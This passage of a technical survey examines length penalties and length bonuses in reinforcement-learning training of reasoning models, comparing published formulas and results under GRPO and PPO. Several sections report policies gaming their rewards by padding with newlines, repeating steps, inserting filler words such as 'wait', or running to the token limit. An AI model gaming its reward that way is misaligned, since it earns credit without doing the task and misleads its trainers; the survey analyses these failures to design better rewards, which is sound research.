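| Correct answers only (Arora and Zanette) | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplicative (Li and colleagues) | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 0.50 | 1.03 | 0 | −0.23 |
| ALP | 0.40 | 0.70 | −0.04 | −0.45 |
| Hard truncation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
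| Soft truncation | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft truncation, scaled by difficulty | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the fixed penalty ranks a wrong answer above a correct one. With this penalty, GRPO would give the short wrong answer an advantage of +0.26 and the long correct one −0.01. ALP keeps the right order here, but it is almost the same as the fixed penalty on a problem that the policy nearly always solves.

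### Subtracting against multiplying

Li and colleagues compared additive and multiplicative length penalties in training. Subtracting a length term made outputs shrink quickly and lowered the task reward at every coefficient they tried, while the task reward kept improving with the multiplicative penalty. They argue that subtraction gives every answer the same incentive for brevity, good or bad, while multiplication makes that incentive proportional to the answer's own reward. With 0/1 rewards, an additive penalty on correct answers alone would have the same property, so the important thing in that case is to exempt wrong answers from the penalty.

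They also compared their method with truncation and with Arora and Zanette's penalty, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The results are for step 800 of training on mathematics problems.

| Reward | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length term | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| Hard truncation, 4K tokens | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |
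| Hard truncation, 8K tokens | 34.8% | 6,684 | 87.6% | 2,918 |
| Arora and Zanette, weight 0.01 | 41.4% | 9,544 | 76.0% | 1,349 |
| Arora and Zanette, weight 0.2 | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |
| Li and colleagues | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

Truncation lowered accuracy on the hard AIME problems. Arora and Zanette's penalty left answers long on AIME but shortened answers to the easier MATH-500 problems until accuracy collapsed. When prompted to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90° counterclockwise, the policy wrote one line of garbled trigonometry and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

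Li and colleagues blame the division by the standard deviation of length. On an easy problem, the correct answers might all be within a few tokens of each other. If the standard deviation is 4 tokens, an extra 8 tokens can incur the same penalty as an extra 6,000 on a hard problem with a standard deviation of 3,000. Dividing by average length instead keeps the penalty in proportion. With $\alpha=0.33$, going from 196 to 204 tokens around an average of 200 lowers the reward by less than 0.01, and going from 6,000 to 12,000 around an average of 9,000 lowers it by 0.13.

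GRPO's normalization probably made the problem worse. When all the answers in a group are correct, only length separates their rewards, so dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels $\alpha$, just as it cancels $\lambda$ in an all-wrong group. That would help explain why even a weight of 0.01 was so harmful. Arora and Zanette used a different algorithm, which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts but does not divide by a standard deviation.

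Training collapsed when Li and colleagues used Kimi k1.5's length penalty, which they attribute to applying the length term to wrong answers as well as correct ones. But even at full weight, the penalty ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, as the table of formulas shows. The problem may again lie in groups where every answer is wrong, because the longer answers lose reward and GRPO rescales the difference.

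With a learned reward, the multiplicative penalty did far better than Singhal and colleagues' penalty had. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, without its reasoning mode, against the Skywork reward model described earlier. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts scored by a model judge, ordinary GRPO raised the score from 77.2 to 90.6 and doubled the average answer length from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With the penalty, the score was 92.8 and the average length was 1,178 tokens. The benchmark did not correct for length, so any bias toward longer answers would have favored ordinary GRPO. The improvement over Singhal and colleagues' result may be due as much to a reward model with less length bias as to the form of the penalty.

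Multiplying the reward by a length discount works only if the reward is never negative. If the reward is −2, halving it for length gives −1, so a longer bad answer scores better. A reward model's raw scores are often negative, so Li and colleagues subtract a reference answer's score and pass the difference through the logistic function, which gives a value between 0 and 1. They also tried penalizing only answers whose learned reward exceeded a threshold, but every threshold they tried gave lower rewards than ordinary GRPO and outputs shorter than the original policy's.

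### When a correct answer gets a negative advantage

A length penalty can rank answers correctly and still update the policy wrongly, because the sign of an answer's advantage determines whether the update makes it more or less likely. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (Tan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes two such errors. A long correct answer can get a negative advantage if its reward falls below the group's average. A wrong answer can get a positive advantage if other answers score even lower for exceeding the length limit.

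Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an overlong one −1. In a group with one correct answer, three wrong ones and four overlong ones, the average score is −0.375. Each wrong answer is 0.375 above the average, which gives it an advantage of +0.54 after dividing by the group's standard deviation, so training makes it more likely.

Tan and colleagues correct the signs of the advantages after computing them, raising any correct answer's advantage to at least the smallest positive value in the group and capping wrong answers' advantages at zero. They combine this with a difficulty-dependent penalty and a smaller weight on text after the policy first reaches the right answer. On four mathematics benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model's average output fell from 7,591 to 4,656 tokens and its accuracy rose from 69.3% to 71.1%. Ordinary GRPO reached 71.3% with 7,263 tokens.

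Li and colleagues prove that no coefficient, however small, avoids the first error when nearly every answer in a group is correct. Advantages sum to zero, so if length is the only difference, the longer answers must be below average. They settle for a weaker condition, that a top-scoring answer of average length should not get a negative advantage:

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1+\alpha}\ \ge\ \operatorname{mean}(R)$$

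where $R_{\max}$ is the highest reward in the group before the discount and the mean is taken after it. Even this can't hold when all answers are correct and their lengths differ, so they drop such groups from training.

### Making allowance for hard problems

Pardinas and colleagues published the training recipe for Apriel-Reasoner, a 15-billion-parameter model from the software company ServiceNow. They trained it with verifiable rewards in mathematics, coding, instruction following, logic puzzles and function calling, with a limit of 16,000 tokens per response. Two setups used soft truncation and differed only in the penalty, which was fixed in one and scaled by difficulty in the other.

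| Penalty | AIME 2025 | Tokens | GPQA | Tokens | MMLU-Pro | Tokens | LiveCodeBench | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.3% | 16,600 | 68.8% | 10,500 | 76.4% | 3,500 | 61.4% | 14,900 |
| Fixed | 71.7% | 11,100 | 68.9% | 4,500 | 75.6% | 1,500 | 67.7% | 7,000 |
| Scaled by difficulty | 78.3% | 11,300 | 69.8% | 5,800 | 77.3% | 1,900 | 70.8% | 7,400 |

Scaling by difficulty raised accuracy on AIME by 6.6 points and token use by 2%. AIME has only 30 problems, so the size of the accuracy gain is uncertain. The 1.7-point gain on MMLU-Pro is less likely to be noise because that benchmark has 12,032 questions, but token use rose by about 28%.

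The AIME results by difficulty fit the intended effect. On the hardest problems, the policy trained with the scaled penalty wrote more than the one trained with the fixed penalty, and its accuracy was 22% instead of 10%. On easier problems, its correct answers were shorter. The reason for this is unclear, since the scaled penalty is never stronger than the fixed one.

The 2025 survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* lists other ways to allow for difficulty. One method adjusts the coefficient during training according to the policy's accuracy. Another, AutoThink, lowers the reward for long correct answers and raises it for long wrong ones. This is meant to encourage thorough attempts, but it also rewards the policy for padding wrong answers.

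### Truncation and the training around it

Truncation saves computation during training because the trainer can stop generating at the limit. It can also shorten answers by itself. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) trained several models with GRPO under a limit of 4,096 tokens. With no other length term, the models gave shorter answers and mostly kept their accuracy. Adding a small penalty shortened the answers further.

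Li and colleagues found a large loss on AIME with truncation. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, blame such losses on the training algorithm and not on truncation itself. Their work at the chip company NVIDIA used a limit of 4,000 tokens and identified three problems:

- Cutting off many answers makes the advantages noisier. Their average variance was 0.40 with a limit of 4,000 tokens and 0.29 with 16,000. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by about three points at a similar length.
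- Entropy collapsed. PPO's clipping was blocking updates to rare words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning, so the researchers raised the upper clipping limit.
- Early in training, all 16 rollouts scored zero on nearly half the prompts. Later, all 16 scored one on about 40% of them. The researchers discarded both kinds of group and sampled replacements. Without this step, outputs settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit.

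With these changes, a 7-billion-parameter model's average output over five mathematics benchmarks fell from 7,747 to 2,405 tokens, and its accuracy rose slightly on all five. Wrong answers shrank more than correct ones. On AIME 2024, wrong answers went from 736 reasoning steps to 131, and correct ones from 245 to 108.

Liu and colleagues then tried other penalties with the same training method. Each gave a different balance of accuracy and length, but none clearly improved on the frontier, so they conclude that optimization matters more than the penalty's form. Their results show that poor training can make a simple penalty look worse than it is.

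Their claim that accuracy does not suffer depends on the comparison. They measured it against the model before training, but reinforcement learning without a length penalty would have improved that model. Li and colleagues tested the released DLER model alongside their own 7-billion-parameter policies:

| Policy | AIME 2024 | Tokens | AIME 2025 | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
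| Before training | 52.4% | 13,213 | 39.4% | 14,032 | 92.1% | 3,994 |
| GRPO, no length term | 57.1% | 11,079 | 44.7% | 12,540 | 92.1% | 5,006 |
| DLER | 49.5% | 3,272 | 35.6% | 3,288 | 93.2% | 1,650 |
| Li and colleagues | 60.1% | 7,923 | 46.9% | 8,582 | 94.0% | 1,764 |

DLER did well on MATH-500, but on the harder problems it scored 8 to 9 points below GRPO without a length penalty. It also used less than a third as many tokens, so the tradeoff may be worthwhile for some uses.

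Liu and colleagues found that a stronger 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They recovered the loss by merging, which meant scaling the largest quarter of the parameter changes by 0.7 and adding them to the original model. Accuracy rose to 66.7%, and outputs across the five benchmarks were still 46% shorter than the original's.

### A collapse to the maximum length

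A length target can fail so badly that outputs end up as long as possible. The blog post *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes a hobby project to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward was minus the distance from that target,

$$R=-\bigl|\,20-\text{number of characters}\,\bigr|$$

with groups of eight, a KL coefficient of 0.001 and a limit of 256 tokens per output. Before the run was 1% of the way through the dataset, the policy was filling all 256 tokens with random numbers on every prompt.

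Every output then had the same very low reward (about −236 if each token was a single digit), so every advantage was zero and only the KL penalty could still change the policy. Training reduced the drift from the reference model, but the outputs did not recover.

This is better described as a failure of optimization than as reward hacking, the author's term, because the policy did not raise its reward. The post does not establish what started it, but GRPO's division by response length may have, since it weakens the penalty on each token of a long failed response.

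The author suggests a larger model, a better prompt, a lower token limit, a stronger KL penalty or a model judge that penalizes incoherent text. Logging the standard deviation of rewards within each group and the share of outputs that reach the limit would also help, because either metric would have revealed the collapse almost immediately.

### The length at which accuracy peaks

How strong a length penalty should be depends on how accuracy changes with output length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* tested this by training many policies with verifiable rewards under penalties of different types and strengths. In most settings, accuracy rose with average output length up to a point, then leveled off or fell. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base did best with the ALP penalty, scoring 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, compared with 19.5% with more than 12,000 tokens when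 trained without a penalty.

The same pattern appeared with three different penalties and on coding problems. It persisted when the researchers raised the limit on test outputs from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, so truncated answers do not explain the decline.

For Qwen3-1.7B, however, training without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalized policy. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the mathematics benchmarks, accuracy for both Qwen3 models rose with output length over the whole range. The best penalty strength also differed between models and types of penalty, so a coefficient from one project is at most a starting point for another.

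To see why long outputs did worse, the researchers sampled many answers to each problem. The most common answer was correct more often as outputs got longer, even where average accuracy had leveled off or fallen. But more of the individual answers differed from the most common one. If a system takes a majority vote over several answers, the best output length may therefore be greater than the one that maximizes single-answer accuracy.

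The study also tried sampling 16 answers and training only on the 8 shortest, without an explicit length penalty. Outputs got longer. The researchers suspect that because the method discarded long answers, training never discouraged the wrong ones among them. Singhal and colleagues' method, which also omits long answers, has the same weakness.

### Choosing a form and a coefficient

Tokens are not always the right thing to charge for. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-R1*, trained a model to list the objects in an image and their positions. The standard accuracy score ignored predictions for categories that were absent from the image, so the policy listed more and more objects and its outputs grew. The researchers multiplied the score by

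$$\min\Bigl(1,\ \frac{\text{number of true objects}}{\text{number of predicted objects}}\Bigr)$$

Under the penalty factor, a policy that lists 12 objects when there are 3 keeps only a quarter of its score. Outputs stayed short, and average precision on a set of everyday photographs rose from 14.2 before training to 21.1, whereas training without the factor lowered it to 11.8. When trainers can count the padding directly, as here, they can penalize it without penalizing useful length.

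For other tasks with verifiable rewards, the safest default is to penalize length only in correct answers, with an allowance for difficulty if it varies widely across prompts. Hard truncation makes sense when computation is scarce and the task rarely needs long reasoning. The limit should be loose enough that most prompts still get some finished answers. The optimal-length study used a limit that fewer than 10% of rollouts exceeded at the start of training.

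A trainer who must use a fixed penalty per token should at least keep $\lambda$ below 1 divided by the maximum length, or about 0.00006 for a limit of 16,000 tokens. This keeps a wrong answer from scoring higher than a correct one, but when every answer in a group is wrong, shorter answers still score higher. With GRPO, the trainer should also discard those groups, or normalize over the whole batch so that $\lambda$ still controls the strength of the penalty.

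For the multiplicative penalty, Li and colleagues try several values of $\alpha$ in a short run at the start of training and count how often their condition on the average-length answer holds. They choose the largest value that satisfies it in at least 99.9% of cases. This gave 0.33 for mathematics and coding, but they used 0.00133, about 250 times smaller, in chat experiments with a learned reward. Raising $\alpha$ to 1 in mathematics shortened outputs further but lost much of the accuracy gain.

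With a learned reward and Singhal and colleagues' penalty, the bias measured within prompts gives a starting value. If the score rises by $b$ per token, the penalty cancels it when

$$N=\frac{s}{b}$$

as in the egg example. The trainer has to measure both quantities again as outputs change.

For any form of length penalty, a few short runs at different penalty strengths are more informative than one long run. The trainer should plot accuracy against length separately for easy and hard problems, because an average can hide a collapse on one group. The trainer should also check what the shorter answers leave out, such as caveats or verification. If outputs shrink sharply in the first steps, limiting the reward for brevity can help. According to the survey, the developers of the reasoning model Light-R1 did this to prevent an early collapse in length.

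## Length bonuses and how policies exploit them

Some trainers reward longer outputs. One reason is to offset a score that favors short text, a long-standing problem in machine translation. A translation system scores a candidate by adding up the log-probabilities of its words. Each of these is negative, so every extra word lowers the total, and a translation that drops part of the sentence can outscore a complete one. If words average −0.5, a full translation of 20 words scores −10 and a truncated one of 12 words scores −6. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (Murray and Chiang, 2018) adds a constant reward for each word. A reward of 0.5 per word would bring both translations to a score of 0. In reinforcement learning, penalties summed over tokens also favor short text, and a length bonus can offset them.

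The translation bonus only helped choose among the outputs of a fixed model. A policy in training changes in response to the bonus, so it can learn to write whatever text earns the bonus most easily.

A length bonus can also keep outputs from shrinking to bare answers. When *Gazal-R1*, a 32-billion-parameter medical model designed to explain its clinical reasoning, was trained with a penalty on overlong responses, its average output fell from about 1,428 tokens to 245 and then recovered to 465. Outputs can also collapse without a penalty. In *Reasoning Under 1 Billion*, Le, Do and colleagues (2025) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model whose responses sometimes shrank to about 10 tokens. One part of the reward favored integers, and the responses became almost entirely digits.

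In recent work, researchers most often add a length bonus to induce longer reasoning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote longer responses as it improved, and many researchers hoped that rewarding length would produce the same improvement. Nearly all of the trials below added the bonus to a verifiable reward.

### A flat rate per token

In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, on spatial questions such as which of two objects is closer to the camera. They used GRPO with a verifiable reward that gave 1 point for the correct answer and 1 for the required format. Accuracy rose, but the written reasoning became trivial. A typical response had one sentence about measuring the distance to each object, followed by an answer.

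They then added 0.001 to the reward for every token. Responses grew much longer, while benchmark accuracy stayed about the same. When asked where a giraffe was in relation to a person, the policy wrote that the giraffe was in the foreground and the person behind it, then that the person was not directly above the giraffe, not directly below it, and so on until it reached the token limit.

This bonus was probably too small to give a wrong answer a higher total reward than a correct one. In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues limited responses to 700 tokens. If the same limit applied here, the bonus was at most 0.7, less than the reward for a correct answer.

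The task also probably didn't need longer reasoning. With one-sentence reasoning and no bonus, the instruct model scored 66.0% on CV-Bench, a test of spatial and visual questions. The base version of the model, whose reasoning got longer during training without any bonus, scored 59.5%.

### Why shrinking the bonus may not help

Under GRPO, a length bonus has the same problem as a length penalty. When every answer in a group is wrong, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the bonus's coefficient, so even a tiny bonus has a large effect. For example, suppose a group has four wrong answers, and each scores −1 plus its length divided by 10,000. Dividing the length by 1,000,000 instead would make the bonus a hundred times smaller but leave the advantages unchanged.

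| Tokens | Reward | Advantage | Reward with 1% of the bonus | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.90 | −1.34 | −0.999 | −1.34 |
| 2,000 | −0.80 | −0.45 | −0.998 | −0.45 |
| 3,000 | −0.70 | +0.45 | −0.997 | +0.45 |
| 4,000 | −0.60 | +1.34 | −0.996 | +1.34 |

The advantages are identical. The update makes the longest wrong answer more likely, and that answer's advantage is not far below the +1.73 that a single correct answer would get in a group of four with no bonus. The small constant that GRPO code usually adds to the standard deviation matters only when the bonus is very small.

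The same bonus has little effect in a group with both correct and wrong answers. If the two shorter answers are correct and score +1 plus the bonus, their advantages are +0.94 and +1.05, while the two wrong answers get −1.05 and −0.94. The bonus therefore has the most influence on problems that the policy always fails or always solves, where the rewards differ only because of length. On problems the policy always fails, padding is also much easier to learn than the solution.

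PPO does not divide by a group's spread, so shrinking the bonus weakens its effect, although many PPO implementations rescale advantages over the whole batch.

### Length as a share of the limit

In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to lengthen reasoning as part of STILL-3, an open project to develop reasoning models. Like Fatemi and colleagues, they had noticed that correct answers tend to be shorter than wrong ones, and they worried that a policy rewarded for correct answers would learn to write less and explore fewer solutions.

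Their most direct remedy added length, as a share of the maximum, to a verifiable reward:

$$R=\frac{|y|}{L_{\max}}+\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if correct}\\ -1 & \text{if wrong}\end{cases}$$

A correct answer always scores above 1 and a wrong one never scores above 0, so correct answers always rank higher. This bonus lengthened outputs more than any other method tested, but accuracy fell because more and more responses reached the length limit before giving an answer.

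The formula makes it profitable to run on when a problem is hard. Suppose a response that reaches the limit counts as wrong, so it scores −1 + 1 = 0. If the policy stops at a fraction $x$ of the limit and has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $2p-1+x$. Stopping is better only if

$$p>\frac{1-x}{2}$$

At a quarter of the limit, this means a 37.5% chance of being right. On problems where the chance is lower, the policy gets more reward by never finishing.

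Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) reproduced this bonus in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* and got the same result. By step 54 of training, 52.9% of outputs had hit the limit and accuracy had dropped severely.

Chen and colleagues also tried three methods that changed which responses the policy learned from without changing the reward formula. The first used only questions whose correct answers were longer, on average, than the wrong ones. The second used questions whose longest correct answer was longer than the shortest wrong one, and trained on only those two answers. The third ignored responses that reached the length limit instead of counting them as wrong. All three hurt accuracy and lengthened outputs, though the third lengthened them only slightly.

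The exception was a bonus for words associated with reasoning. It replaced the length term with

$$\frac{\min(A,\,20)}{20}$$

where $A$ is the number of times a response uses "however", "but", "wait", "verify" or "alternatively". Outputs got longer without the loss of accuracy. This is a modest success, since the researchers do not report that the bonus made the policy more accurate, and a policy could collect all of it by writing "wait" 20 times. The cap probably kept the bonus harmless, because that exploit costs 20 words and not thousands of tokens.

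Without any bonus, the same team's 32-billion-parameter base model improved from 2.1% to 37.1% on AIME 2024 while its responses grew from about 500 tokens. Chen and colleagues conclude that longer responses are a result of better reasoning, not its cause. Their failed bonuses support the claim that length does not cause better reasoning. However, as an earlier section explained, the algorithm can also lengthen outputs for reasons other than better reasoning.

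### Steps and filler checks

A bonus can also stop at a fixed length. In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) trained 3-billion-parameter vision-language models to answer questions about charts with step-by-step explanations. Their reward scored the answer, the format, the chart type, a reconstructed data table and the explanation's similarity to reference explanations. It also gave 1 point to responses between 150 and 400 tokens long and 0 to all others.

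Early in training, some policies filled the required length with newline characters or repeated the same step. The researchers warn that this can make a policy collapse suddenly and never recover. They believe it happens because small models that rarely wrote out their reasoning suddenly had an incentive to write much more.

They split the bonus into steps, with 0.5 points from 100 tokens and the full point above 150, so that the policy could lengthen its responses gradually. They also gave no reward to responses with more than five newlines in a row.

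The newline check is easy to evade because it covers only one kind of filler. The steps address a different problem. Without them, a policy that writes 50-token answers gets no extra reward for writing 60 or 90 tokens, so it has no gradual route to 150. Sinha and colleagues did not publish a comparison with and without these changes, so the contribution of each is unknown.

Their version of GRPO has another safeguard, which they do not discuss as one. It divides by the larger of 1 and the group's standard deviation:

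$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\max\bigl(1,\ \operatorname{std}(r)\bigr)}$$

With this rule, the four wrong answers in the example above would get advantages of −0.15, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.15. Dividing the bonus by 100 would also divide these advantages by 100, so the coefficient would again control the strength of the bonus.

### Paying only wrong answers to be longer

A flat length bonus rewards padding even in correct answers. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) designed a reward that gives higher scores to shorter responses when the answer is correct and to longer ones when it is wrong, to encourage the policy to think longer about problems it cannot yet solve.

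They started from Llama-3.1-8B, which they had first trained on long worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model, and used PPO with a verifiable reward. With a plain reward of 1 for a correct answer, outputs grew past the context limit of about 16,000 tokens and training accuracy dropped, at times to nearly zero. They then replaced the plain reward with a cosine curve:

$$R=r_L+\frac{r_0-r_L}{2}\Bigl(1+\cos\frac{\pi|y|}{L_{\max}}\Bigr)$$

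Here $r_0$ is the reward at length zero and $r_L$ is the reward as the response approaches the length limit. (The formula in the paper's appendix swaps the two, contrary to the definitions in its text.) As the response gets longer, the reward for a correct answer falls from 2 to 1, and the reward for a wrong answer rises from −10 to 0. A response that reaches the limit scores −10.

| Length as a share of the limit | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | Just under 100% | 100% |
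|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.00 | 1.85 | 1.50 | 1.15 | 1.00 | −10 |
| Wrong | −10.00 | −8.54 | −5.00 | −1.46 | 0.00 | −10 |

The cosine reward stabilized length and training accuracy, and scores on other benchmarks improved.

But going from the shortest response to the longest on this curve raises the reward for a wrong answer by 10 points and lowers the reward for a correct one by only 1. If extra text does not change the probability $p$ of a correct answer, padding increases the expected reward whenever $10(1-p)>p$, or when $p$ is below about 91%. The reward therefore encourages padding on most hard problems, although the trainers intended it to encourage thought.

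The settings have large effects. When Yeo and colleagues made the reward for correct answers rise with length, from 0 to 10, outputs grew explosively and performance suffered, even though wrong answers earned nothing. Lowering the reward for correct answers relative to the penalty for wrong ones also lengthened outputs. They interpret this as learned risk aversion, because the policy has to be more confident before ending with an answer is worthwhile. Halfway to the length limit, with the rewards in the table, an answer must be at least 77% likely to be right for its expected reward to be positive. If correct answers earned 9.5 there instead of 1.5, 34% would be enough.

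### Repetition penalties

With enough training, the policy learned to exploit the cosine reward. On hard questions it lengthened its responses by repeating itself, and it used the word "alternatively" less often, which suggests that it tried fewer approaches.

Yeo and colleagues responded with a repetition penalty. When a 40-token sequence repeats one from earlier in the response, each token in the repeat receives a penalty of 0.05. Repeating a 200-token passage therefore incurs a total penalty of 10, before any discounting. The cosine reward for a wrong answer rises by at most about 0.0011 per token, so the penalty for verbatim repetition far exceeds the reward for the added length.

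They applied the penalty to the repeated tokens rather than at the end of the response, so that the training signal would identify the tokens at fault. They also gave each part of the reward its own discount factor, which limits how far back credit propagates, much as $\lambda$ does in PPO.

| Discount, correctness | Discount, repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro (1,000 questions) |
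|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 50.4% | 3.5% | 20.6% | 32.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7% | 5.0% | 25.7% | 34.5% |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0% | 4.6% | 26.0% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8% | 3.8% | 24.5% | 33.3% |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5% | 2.1% | 19.5% | 30.7% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 15.6% | 25.5% |

Discounting the repetition penalty slightly, with a factor of 0.999, gave the best results on three of the four benchmarks. Discounting the correctness reward hurt performance. With a factor of 0.99, the policy did worse than before reinforcement learning because early steps toward a correct answer got almost no credit. It also used "alternatively" more often as it abandoned one approach after another.

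The count of "alternatively" fell when the policy padded its answers and rose when it gave up too quickly. The count of such words is therefore a poor measure of reasoning, and a bonus for them, like the one in STILL-3, needs an independent check on accuracy.

In a separate comparison, adding the repetition penalty to the cosine reward improved benchmark results and shortened outputs. The researchers found that the penalty had to be stronger when training accuracy was low, which fits the 91% threshold above because a policy gains more from length when it is wrong more often.

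A check for repeated sequences catches only exact copies. The list of places the person was not, relative to the giraffe, would pass until it began to repeat, since each sentence differs from the last. A policy that rephrases its filler could avoid the penalty entirely.

### The cosine reward in very small models

Le and colleagues tried the cosine reward on three models with 1 billion parameters or fewer. They trained the models with GRPO on grade-school mathematics, using verifiable rewards for correctness and format and a 200-token limit. The table gives final accuracy on GSM8K, a test of such problems, averaged over three runs.

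| Model | Before training | No length reward | Cosine reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27.8% | 27.5% | 29.4% |
| Falcon3-1B | 32.9% | 10.9% | 35.3% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 26.3% | 36.2% | 37.6% |

On average, the cosine reward did better than training without a length reward, especially for Falcon3-1B, but individual runs could still fail badly. In one run with the smallest model, outputs reached the 200-token limit early in training while none of the rewards rose. The cosine reward also did poorly when Le and colleagues trained that model on 2,000 harder problems. They again attribute this to a collapse in response length.

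Small models may be especially prone to this because they are usually wrong, so almost all of their answers are scored by the half of the reward that increases with length. When a GRPO group contains no correct answers, the policy can learn only from differences in length and format. A reward for resembling earlier successful responses and differing from failed ones beat the cosine reward on GSM8K with two of the three models, and none of the runs with it collapsed.

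### A bonus that rises in stages

In *LenGuard-GPC* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the length bonus offsets another part of the reward. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model to answer spatial questions about several photographs of one scene. Besides verifiable rewards for the answer and its format, they wanted a signal about the reasoning itself. For each training question, a stronger model wrote a one-sentence hint. The policy answered without the hint, and the team then measured how much the hint would have changed the policy's prediction at each token, as a KL divergence $D_t$. They subtracted 0.005 times the sum of $D_t$ over the response from the reward.

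Because the penalty is a sum over tokens, it favors short answers. A flat bonus for passing a minimum length would offset this, but Tao and colleagues argue that the policy would then stop just past the minimum, since further tokens would add to the penalty and earn nothing. Their staged bonus keeps rising for a while:

$$\ell(|y|)=\begin{cases}0 & |y|<160\ \text{or}\ |y|>768\\[2pt] 0.25+0.00025\,(|y|-160) & 160\le|y|\le 360\\[2pt] 0.30 & 360<|y|\le 768\end{cases}$$

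Between 160 and 360 tokens, each extra token adds 0.00025 to the reward and subtracts $0.005\,D_t$, so continuing raises the reward only if $D_t$ is below 0.05. Longer reasoning therefore raises the reward when the hint would hardly change the policy's predictions and lowers it when the hint would change them a lot.

This moves the incentive to stop at a boundary but does not remove it. A policy whose $D_t$ stays below 0.05 has an incentive to reach 360 tokens but not to go further. If $D_t$ averages more than about 0.31, even the jump of 0.25 at 160 tokens does not make up for the reward lost in getting there.

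The paper reports these results on MMSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning across several images:

| Training | Overall accuracy | Multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1% | 29.8% |
| GRPO with the verifiable reward | 32.2% | 21.2% |
| With the hint penalty, no length bonus | 33.5% | 24.8% |
| With the hint penalty and the staged bonus | 36.1% | 24.8% |

The staged bonus accounts for 2.6 points of the overall gain. The bonus made no difference on multi-step questions, where one might expect longer reasoning to help most. Every trained policy did worse on those questions than the original model. The largest gain was on questions about a region's position relative to the camera, from 47.0% to 55.4%.

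Tao and colleagues did not report a run with a flat bonus, so their argument for the stages lacks experimental support. They also did not report output length without the bonus, which would show whether the bonus prevented a collapse. With both the bonus and the hint penalty, outputs averaged 262 tokens on MMSI-Bench and 122 on another spatial benchmark, compared with 308 and 197 under ordinary GRPO. The researchers interpret the 122-token average, which is below the point where the bonus begins, as a sign that the policy adapts its length to easier questions. It could equally mean that the hint penalty outweighed the bonus on those questions.

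### When format and length were enough

Xin and colleagues report a case where a length reward worked surprisingly well. They trained models on mathematics problems without checking the answers at all. A response earned 1 point if its mathematical format was valid, plus a length term that depends on $x$, its length as a share of the limit:

$$\ell=\begin{cases}1-\Bigl(1-\dfrac{x}{p}\Bigr)^2 & x\le p\\[8pt] 1-2\Bigl(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\Bigr)^2 & x>p\end{cases}$$

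In this formula, $p$ sets the length at which the term peaks. The term starts at 0, rises to 1 when $x=p$, and falls to −1 at the limit. With $p=0.5$ and a limit of 3,072 tokens, it peaked at 1,536 tokens. A response with an invalid format could not score above 0.

The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition problems after GRPO.

| Model | Before training | Correct answers rewarded | Format only | Format and length |
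|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 43.1% | 41.0% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 64.5% | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B (further trained on mathematics) | 18.7% | 38.7% | 30.4% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3% | 13.1% | 13.2% | 13.7% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6% | 32.9% | 27.7% | 31.8% |

Format alone produced most of the gain for the Qwen models and DeepSeek-Math. The length term added 0.1 to 5.3 points and helped the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Llama and Mathstral most. Xin and colleagues argue that the models could already do the mathematics and that training only taught them to present it properly. As evidence, they sampled 64 answers to each MATH-500 problem from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and found at least one correct answer for 94.0% of problems before training and 94.4% after.

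The improvement over rewarding correct answers is less certain. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it was 3.8 points, and more than half of that came from solving 10 AIME problems instead of 8. Xin and colleagues also tried a length term with the same peak but straight sides. Its average was 51.0%, slightly below the result for format alone. They describe the two length terms' results as similar and conclude that the exact shape does not matter much, but either the shape does matter or the results vary by several points from run to run.

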